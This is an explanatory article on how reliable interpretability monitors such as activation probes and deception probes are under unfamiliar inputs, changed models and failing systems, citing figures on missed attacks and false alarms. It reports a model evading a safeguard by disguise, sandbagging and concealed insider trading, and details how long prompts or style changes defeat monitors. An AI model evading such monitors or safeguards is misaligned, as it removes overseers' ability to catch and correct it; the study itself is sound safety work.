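# How far overseers can trust readings from inside an AI model under abnormal conditions

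## What a reading from inside a model tells an overseer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network, rather than only its output. Its tools convert the numbers a model computes while producing an answer into a score, a labelled feature or a few sentences of description that a person can use. A *reading* is what such a tool reports, and an *overseer* is a person who sees readings and can act on them by blocking the model, escalating the case or investigating it.

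Overseers most need readings when the input is strange, the model has started to behave differently, or the system is failing. But researchers build and check the tools mostly on ordinary data, and a tool that works there can stop working under other conditions without any visible sign. This now matters in practice because one such tool, the probe, has moved from analysis into deployment (Khatri, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). Google has put probes against misuse into user-facing versions of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

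### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing steps, the *layers*. At each layer the model holds one list of numbers for each token. That list is the *activation* for that token at that layer, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

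new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, a small network, transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Because every layer adds to what is already there, the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, which makes it a common place to take a reading.

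Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in advance, and Barez and colleagues note that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Tools therefore look mostly for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

### Scores, features and descriptions

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score. To train one, a developer collects texts with known answers, runs the model on them, stores the activations and fits a set of weights, one for each entry in the activation. In a linear probe, the score is the weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, and a further function often maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the question before training. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) lists typical questions: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is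 harmful to a human, and whether the assistant followed the user's instruction. If a user writes that he has swallowed twice his dose of a heart drug and asks if he can wait until morning, a high-stakes probe might return only a number, such as 0.94. According to the same paper, tens to hundreds of labelled examples are enough to train such a probe, and they are almost always synthetic, so the probe may have been checked under only a narrow range of conditions.

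A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It does not need a question in advance. People or another language model then label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is strong. The reading is a list of these labelled directions, or features, with their strengths.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an episode in which a safeguard blocked an earlier version of the model from launching a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising what it was doing. During this and similar episodes, features labelled as concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware of their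 own deception, even where their text left this unclear. In June 2026, it again used interpretability analyses to conclude that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Inferring awareness from an active labelled feature is a big step. It requires at least that the label mean the same thing in these unusual episodes as in the texts on which the label was based.

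An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues give LatentQA as an example. Its developers prompt a model to put a brief note of triumphant hubris into its next reply, take the activation at the last token of that prompt, and ask the verbaliser how the assistant crafts its responses. The right answer is that the replies briefly convey self-assured victory. An overseer gets a readable sentence, usually without an estimate of how often such sentences are wrong.

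### From activation to decision

A probe can produce a score for every token, but an overseer acts on whole conversations or tasks, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking their mean or maximum. The system then compares the combined score with a *threshold*. If the score is above the threshold, an alarm may stop the model, escalate the request or call a person. A score below the threshold is a *quiet reading*, which usually triggers no action and which an overseer may take to mean that nothing is wrong.

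Barez and colleagues sketch a system that turns a model's features into a flag for an overseer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation at each token as a set of features, an algorithm traces which features drive which, and a separate model monitors the result. If features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate and then affect the next word, the system pauses, records what it found and asks for human review. This process reduces thousands of numbers to a flag on a screen, and the flag can represent something other than what the viewer assumes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a control-room light showed the signal sent to a relief valve, not the valve's position.

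Two error rates describe how a threshold performs. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of bad cases that it misses. *Recall* is one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

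Both rates need a unit, such as per task or per chance for an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers a harmless task with ten chances for an alarm, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who read "5%" as the rate per task would underestimate that probability by a factor of eight.

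Researchers often summarise a probe with a number that involves no threshold at all, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is inverted. Because AUROC averages over all pairs, it is a poor guide to the few very high scores that determine where a strict threshold has to go.

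Gao shows that a monitor can be good at ranking bad cases above harmless ones and still miss the bad cases at a fixed threshold. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an AI agent. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal, based on its state just after it took in the planted text. One monitor ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set that threshold high enough to clear nearly all of a separate group of harmless cases, and no case in the test, harmless or bad, scored above it. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample is small (Gao had required 40 bad cases in advance and labels the support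 insufficient), and each case pooled ten attempts by the agent. In the same study, activations did help on a set of high-stakes inputs, where a monitor that added them to features of the text caught 64% of bad cases at its 5% false-alarm setting, against 38% for the text features alone.

### When a reading is valid

A reading is *valid* when it bears the same relation to the state it reports as it did in testing. For an overseer, this means that its error rates in the present conditions match those the overseer assumes. A valid reading can still be wrong in a given case. A probe that misses four in ten bad cases gives valid readings if the overseer knows that rate and plans for it. Even a far better probe gives invalid readings where its recall has dropped without the overseer's knowledge. For a labelled feature, the relevant rates are how often the concept is present when the feature is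 active, and how often the feature stays at zero when the concept is present. For a written description, the relevant rate is the share of its claims that are true.

A reading's *tested range* is the set of conditions under which someone has checked it against known cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a tool was developed on and the data it is now used on. Even a careful statistical guarantee doesn't hold after such a shift. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify, with 95% confidence, any threshold at a false positive rate of 5%, and the certificate covers only new cases from the same distribution as those 59. A tool usually gives no error message when its inputs fall outside that distribution. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors built on SAE features can silently miss dangerous activations if the features no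 longer track their concepts on the new inputs.

An example with invented figures shows how this affects a reading that flags nothing. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad. Recall is 90% in the tested range and 1% outside it, and the false positive rate is 1% in both.

| | Tested range (recall 90%) | Outside it (recall 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 90 | 1 |
| Bad cases with a quiet reading | 10 | 99 |
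| Harmless cases flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Harmless cases with a quiet reading | 98,901 | 98,901 |
| Chance that a quiet case is bad | about 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged case is bad | about 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the tested range, a quiet reading cuts the chance of a bad case about tenfold, but outside that range the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, the same as before the reading. In general, a quiet reading multiplies the odds of a bad case by (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false positive rate). When recall equals the false positive rate, this factor is 1 and the reading carries no information. If recall is lower still, a quiet reading slightly raises the odds.

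The overseer would have trouble noticing this. Total alarms fall by 8%, from 1,089 to 1,000, and a change in the mix of traffic could cause the same drop. No log records the missed cases as misses. The harm comes from the overseer's decisions, since someone who believes the risk is 1 in 9,900 may skip a check that a risk of 1 in 1,000 would have justified.

### The origin of the concern

The worry predates monitors for language models. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes it for simple models that imitate a complicated one so that people can understand it. In one example, a system makes its decisions from a variable x₂ alone. In the available data x₂ always moves together with another variable, x₁, so an explanation that mentions only x₁ agrees with the system every time. If the two variables instead vary independently, and each is positive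 half the time, the explanation agrees with the system only half the time, though neither has changed. Lakkaraju and colleagues pointed out that many of the faults people hope to find with explanations also involve distribution shift, such as a medical model that fails at a second hospital. They proposed choosing the explanation with the smallest worst-case error over a set of possible shifts. However, someone has to specify that set, and they conceded that people often do not know in advance which shifts will matter.

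A probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the one its developer meant it to detect. If the two always occur together in the test data, the developer cannot tell from that data which one the probe tracks.

### Three abnormal conditions

Some departures from the test conditions are harmless. Khatri trained 768 probes under one serving configuration and ran them under others, changing the batch size and the numerical precision, both of which alter the activations slightly. On identical prompts only 0.076% of verdicts changed. The departures that threaten validity alter what the model is processing or how it processes it, and they come in three main forms. (A model trained against a monitor may also learn to defeat it, which is a separate problem.)

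With *unfamiliar inputs*, the model hasn't changed since the developers tested it, but the text is unlike any in the test. It may be much longer, for example, or on a new subject. The activations may then lie in a region where nobody has checked the probe's weights or the feature's label.

*Changed behaviour or weights* can make a reading unreliable even on familiar text. Further training changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces a different activation, but the probe stays the same. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or an SAE from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) works less well on another. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, for instance when instructions lead a model to mislead its user in a way that no test case included.

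In *a system that is failing at its task*, the model is unchanged and the request may have been ordinary, but the run has gone wrong. For example, an agent has acted on a false result or keeps repeating a step that does not work. Each new step takes in the text of the earlier ones, including the mistakes, so the model's own output moves it away from the tested range. Khatri's experiment shows on a small scale how much generated text can matter. When two runs from the same prompt had diverged in their tokens, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts differed between them, compared with 0.12–0.15% when the tokens were still the same. Those probes judged sentiment and spam, and a changed verdict is not necessarily wrong. But if developers tested a monitor mainly on runs that went well, they have not measured its recall on the runs in which an overseer would most want to consult it.

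## Probes on unfamiliar inputs and in failing systems

A probe can give a wrong reading on an unfamiliar input even when it scores each token correctly, because the rule that combines the token scores into one number can fail as texts get longer. In tests by Google, one probe detected 86% of attacks in short prompts but under 1% in very long ones, mostly because of this rule. In other cases, the token scores themselves no longer indicate what the probe was trained to detect, which is harder to diagnose and repair.

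### From token scores to one number

A linear probe's score for a single token is a weighted sum. With xₜ for the activation at token t, w for the weights and b for the constant, it is

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

The function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a probe's score, z, to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, so 0 is a natural threshold for an alarm.

A probe gives one score for each token in a text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of reducing these scores to one, and four of the methods are relevant here.

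| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) ÷ n |
| Maximum | the largest zₜ |
| Rolling window | the largest mean of any k neighbouring scores |
| Attention | a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ, with weights aₜ that add up to 1 |

In an attention probe, a second learned list of weights, u, determines how much each token counts. The weight of token t, aₜ, is exp(u · xₜ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, so the probe can learn to give filler text very little influence. Averaging instead gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n, while taking the maximum uses only the token with the highest score.

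### Dilution and stray alarms

An invented example shows how text length affects these rules. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, and a text contains 100 harmful tokens that score +4 each and 100 harmless tokens that score −1 each. The mean is (400 − 100) ÷ 200 = +1.5, so the alarm goes off. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear among 900,000 harmless ones, the mean is (400 − 900,000) ÷ 900,100, or about −1, and the alarm does not go off. The probe still gives each harmful token +4 and each harmless token −1. With 100 harmful tokens, 401 harmless ones are enough to pull the mean below 0.

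Lowering the threshold for long texts would hardly help. Without harmful tokens, the long text would average exactly −1, and the 100 harmful tokens raise that average by less than 0.001. Ordinary differences between long documents are probably larger.

Attention can prevent dilution only if the weights are extreme enough. For the long text to trigger the alarm, each harmful token needs more than 2,250 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short text, a quarter of a harmless token's weight is enough. Training only on short texts does little to teach the probe such a large ratio.

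The maximum has no trouble with dilution, since the highest score is +4 in both texts. Its fault is the opposite one. Suppose that each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. In a harmless text of 200 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is 0.02%. In a harmless text of 900,000 tokens it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

This assumes that tokens are independent. In real text, stray high scores probably cluster, so fewer texts would contain one, but the risk still grows with length.

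A rolling window is a compromise. With a window of ten tokens, one stray +4 among nine scores of −1 gives a mean of −0.5 and no alarm, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more still gives +4. But because the rule takes the maximum over all windows, false alarms still become more likely as the text gets longer. The rule also works badly when the evidence is spread thinly over a long conversation.

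Stray high scores also cause false alarms in much shorter texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Harmless expert discussions contain the same technical terms as harmful requests, and rules that emphasise the highest scores let a few of these terms decide the outcome. The false alarms persisted even in earlier work that trained probes on plenty of harmless specialist text. He and colleagues instead averaged the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each, and during training they penalised scattered spikes in harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The windows may overlap, so a single passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight.

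### Google's probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how input length affects probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Neither the training set nor the data the researchers used to set the thresholds contained long prompts.

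For the test they built prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini name public code repositories with related content, and filled the prompt with that code. For the attacks they did the same with harmful requests, placing them before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. Short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. For each kind of probe they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data.

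Most of these probes have several *heads*, separate sets of scoring weights whose results the probe adds up. They also pass each activation through a small network before scoring it. The two linear probes have neither the multiple heads nor the network.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
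| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

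The mean linear probe's results on long prompts are close to the worst case for an overseer. When the probe doesn't flag a short prompt, the odds that the prompt is an attack fall by a factor of about seven. On long prompts, the probe flags 0.87% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary prompts, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds by less than half a percent. The low false alarm rate would also make the probe appear to be working properly.

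The two linear probes come close to a controlled experiment on the rule for combining token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained both in the same way, using the mean. At the time of use, they switched one to the maximum of a moving average, in which each new token counts for half and older tokens count for progressively less. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the token scores must already have contained the information that was lost by taking the mean. However, the new rule also triggered an alarm on 13.55% of ordinary long prompts.

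The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and flagged no ordinary long prompts, as one would expect if its weights were too even. Kramár and colleagues at one point describe it as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but their own figures show the reverse. Switching a probe trained with attention to the maximum rule eliminated the misses, but the probe then flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts. If tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.6 million per token would produce that many, and no test on short prompts could measure a rate that small.

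A probe's results on short prompts can be a poor guide to its results on long ones. The maximum-based probe with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts, about the same as the mean linear probe, but 82.14% of long ordinary prompts.

The researchers selected the rolling-window probe, which computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for long prompts do not fit in the chips' memory and have to be loaded in pieces.

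These differences are somewhat uncertain. The researchers removed long attacks whose core request also appeared in the training data, which left only 436 of 2,147, and the error bars are wide. The rolling-window probe beat the mean linear probe in every resampling of the results, but the best few designs were statistically indistinguishable from each other. The researchers also knew that length would be the problem and designed the new probes for it. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can fix a known shift with few resources, but much weaker evidence about shifts that nobody has thought of.

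In multi-turn attacks, for example, the harmful intent emerges gradually, and the training data held only 41 such attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34%, so neither remedy for prompt length solved this problem. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

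Replacing the probe with a model that reads the prompt itself does not guarantee better results either. When instructed to classify the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

### Why the high-stakes probes did better

McKenzie and colleagues got a more encouraging result with probes that detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, written by GPT-4o in four languages and several tones, and then tested them on six other datasets. These included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, posts about mental health, and requests that involved software tools. The attention probe, which read activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these unfamiliar texts. A classifier based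 on word counts did far worse, so the probe was detecting more than alarming words.

An attention probe did well in one test but missed most long attacks in the other, so the type of probe does not explain the contrast with Gemini. In a side experiment, Kramár and colleagues found attention probes among the best on 12 public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source.

The most obvious difference is length. The training texts for the high-stakes probes ran from about 20 to 200 words, and no text in the study exceeded 4,000 tokens, while the long Gemini prompts averaged more than 200 times that limit. The texts also differ in where the evidence is. Whether a medical conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole text, which McKenzie and colleagues suggest is why the mean and attention rules beat the maximum in their test. An attack hidden in a million tokens of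 code occupies a tiny part of the text, which makes the mean an especially poor choice.

The high-stakes probes showed the same fault on a small scale when the researchers tried to mislead them with handwritten prompts. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a harmless request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. A single word could also mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

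The two teams also measured success differently, which accounts for part of the gap. McKenzie and colleagues reported AUROC, which involves no threshold, while Kramár and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance and counted errors. At the threshold that gives 1% false positives on the test data, the best high-stakes probe catches only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tried. They therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a second model. An operator facing new kinds of text could not set the threshold to give 1% false positives, because that requires knowing which cases are harmless.

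The test was also milder in other respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of "high-stakes" hardly shifted between them, and the researchers removed cases that it rated as ambiguous. Human annotators agreed well with its labels. The Gemini tests, by contrast, deliberately included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Even on this milder test, the high-stakes probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, a failure that an average over six datasets can hide. The researchers do not know why the probes did worse on these posts.

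Probes seem able to transfer well to new subjects and styles if the texts are of similar length and the evidence is spread through them in a similar way. Where transfer is imperfect, a few labelled examples from the new setting can help. Adding just 32 noticeably improved the high-stakes probes. An operator can easily take this precaution for a foreseeable shift, but not for conditions that have not yet occurred.

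### When the weights no longer fit

A better rule for combining token scores cannot help if the scores no longer indicate what the probe was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines this problem in probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. It projects the activations onto two dimensions chosen to track correctness. Correct and incorrect answers separate partly when the projection is fitted on the same kind of data, but the separation largely disappears when it is fitted on a different task. A new linear probe trained on the new data still works well, so the information is still in the activations, but its relation to correctness has changed and the old weights point in the wrong direction. The effect was clearest for long answers, and its size depended heavily on how the researchers measured correctness.

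A probe can perform poorly even when a person would see little difference between the new inputs and those it was developed on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe developed on MATH, a collection of competition math problems, had an AUROC of only 0.63 when applied to the same model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. A probe that described each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples reached 0.753. However, the two kinds of probe performed about equally on a task with harmful and toxic text (0.779 and 0.783), so the method does not help in every case.

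Some probes remain useful on unfamiliar inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model has confused which item in its prompt belongs to which person or thing. The researchers trained it once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding filler text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. The mean advantage was 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). When two changes were combined, the advantage persisted in five of the six models.

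That is evidence against the view that probes always fail outside their training data. But it compares the probe with another signal that may also have become worse, so the probe could remain the better of the two even if its own readings stopped being valid. The error this probe detects is also much narrower and better defined than categories like "high-stakes" and "harmful", and the experimenters changed conditions along dimensions they controlled.

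### A robot that is failing at its task

In the cases so far, the input was unfamiliar but the model was not necessarily failing. Failure is easier to study in a simulated robot, because the simulator can record when a task goes wrong. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a probe can identify the moments before a failure. They used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks.

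The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 when they covered part of every image with a black rectangle. They recorded one activation per step and trained a linear probe to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from earlier steps and from successful attempts. They then tested the probe on failed attempts with covered images, counting the last 15 steps before the failure as the target. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 at the best of the three layers they tried. For comparison, they measured how much the robot's chosen action varied when they shifted the image slightly. This measure, which doesn't require access to the activations, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

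The 0.972 is less impressive than it looks because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe was tested on near-repetitions of attempts it had been trained on. Mahato and Ren say they have shown a separation in hindsight, not prediction on new attempts. The failure times come from automatic rules that nobody checked by hand. If no rule fired, the time limit counted as the moment of failure, so in those attempts a probe that only tracked how long the robot had been running would also score well.

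They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to failed attempts in which the camera image jumped about. Its AUROC fell to 0.689, which is still better than guessing. This suggests that the probe responded to more than the black rectangle, although it may have responded to poor image quality in general. A cruder reading, based only on the difference between average activations in failed and successful attempts, went from 0.654 to 0.635, so most of the trained probe's advantage over it disappeared when the disturbance changed. A third disturbance, a shift in colour, gave no information because the robot never failed under it. That is odd for a system that failed 43 times out of 100 with normal images, and it is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

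*ActProbe* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of weak transfer. In robot models, the activations mix the appearance of the scene with what the robot is doing, and the two are hard for a small probe to separate. A new scene can then change the score even if the robot behaves as before. *ActProbe* uses the robot's actions instead. The action-based signal in the OpenVLA study was useless, so the choice of action measure must matter a great deal.

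### Precision when bad cases are rare

Despite its AUROC of 0.972, the OpenVLA probe scored only 0.352 on another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are really bad. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, while a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of bad cases in the data, which can be far below 0.5.

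The two measures diverge because precision depends on how common the bad cases are:

precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

AUROC does not depend on p, the share of bad cases, because it only compares a random bad case with a random harmless one. In the robot study, p was small. One reading only slightly better than guessing had an AUPRC of 0.035 on the same steps, so probably about 3% of the steps were target steps.

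An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 steps are targets, and that 272 of the 9,700 harmless steps score higher than every target while the rest score lower. Each target then outranks 97.2% of the harmless steps, so the AUROC is 0.972. But an overseer who checks the steps from the highest score down goes through 272 false alarms before reaching the first target. When the overseer has found all 300 targets, only 52% of the checked steps are targets. The AUPRC is about 0.33, close to the value in the study. If there were as many targets as harmless steps, and the same share of harmless steps outranked the targets, the AUPRC would be about 0.90.

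After the change to a jumping camera image, the probe's AUPRC was 0.062, only about twice what random ranking would achieve if targets were about as common as before.

The same arithmetic applies to the high-stakes probes, which McKenzie and colleagues tested on datasets with equal numbers of high- and low-stakes texts. With recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 98% of flagged texts in such a dataset are high-stakes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the figure would be about 4%, or one in 24. An overseer might well start to dismiss the probe's alarms, even though its recall and false positive rate had not changed.

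Mahato and Ren also counted how often their probe would interrupt the robot. They set the threshold so that 5% of steps with normal images scored above it, and required two such steps in a row for a warning. The probe then gave 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot also fails with normal images. They set the threshold on these same attempts, so the count may be higher on new ones.

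*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) proposes a design that addresses several of these weaknesses. It limits both the false positive rate and the share of failures that the probe does not flag early enough, and it counts a detection only if it comes before the failure. It also tests whether the limits hold on tasks that were not used to set them. This test matters most to an overseer, because a warning threshold tuned on familiar tasks is least certain to work on unfamiliar ones, where the robot is also more likely to need help.

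## Deception probes when the model's behaviour changes

A deception probe estimates from a model's activations whether the model is misleading its user. Early deception probes separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, but in later tests some ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Researchers have suggested that the probes' training data may have been too uniform, that deception may be several different things, or that the probes may have learned something that only coincided with lying in that data. Updates to the model can also make a probe less accurate, and some kinds of update reduce accuracy far more than others.

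### Training on contrasting instructions

Most of the work starts from a method that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a developer takes a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and inserts it as the model's reply in two conversations. The developer uses the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

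The probe is a weighted sum of the kind described earlier, fitted to predict which instruction the model received. The developer leaves out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe uses the model's state from before the statement turns out to be true or false. The developer scores a new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on one-line facts, but the probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on much richer scenarios. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (*sandbagging*). However, the probes sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

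### Narrow training data

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes depend on writing style, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive instructions, and Kumar trained probes on the activation at the last token of each reply. On new replies of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate, formal academic or sarcastic.

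| Model | AUROC, ordinary style | Mean AUROC, eight other styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

In the largest model, no style gave an AUROC above 0.544. Kumar attributes this to the neutral style of the training prompts, which led the probe to learn slight differences in tone between honest and deceptive replies. A style instruction overwrites these differences, and larger models follow such instructions more closely.

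If so, more varied training data should help. Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

Most of the improvement in the 27B model, however, came from changing the probe's layer. Kumar selected the layer again for this experiment and moved from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The change of layer therefore accounts for 0.436 of the gain and the varied training data for 0.062. Probes at both layers were nearly perfect on ordinary replies, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer either. The choice of layer may also explain the apparent weakness of large models, since the plain probes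 for the 4B and 27B models did about equally well in the second experiment.

It is also unclear what the improved probes detect. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the 27B model, the original probe separated these answers from honest replies about as well as it separated actual lies (AUROC 0.998 and 1.000). The probe seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not the model obeys. Kumar points out that this could still be useful for monitoring intent. But it is weak evidence about a model that starts to deceive without being told to.

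### Different kinds of deception

Probes fail to transfer between datasets that contain different kinds of lies, and style does not explain why. In Kumar's 27B model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict beliefs they otherwise state. A probe trained on MASK scored 0.402 on the instructed lies. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the other dataset did not help on average.

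Kumar concludes that no single direction in the activations corresponds to deception in general. The failed transfers support this, but another of Kumar's arguments does not. A probe restricted to the first *principal component*, the direction along which the activations vary most, scored between 0.61 and 0.80, which Kumar takes as evidence against a single direction. But the ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was 0.998 or more on the same data. The direction of greatest variation is therefore not the one that best separates lies from honest replies.

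Natarajan and colleagues tested whether different lies need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each of the other factors explained less than 3%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

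| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

A better universal probe gained 0.032, while matching the probe to the dataset gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results, which would produce some gain even if the probes differed only by luck. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so luck can explain only part of the difference.

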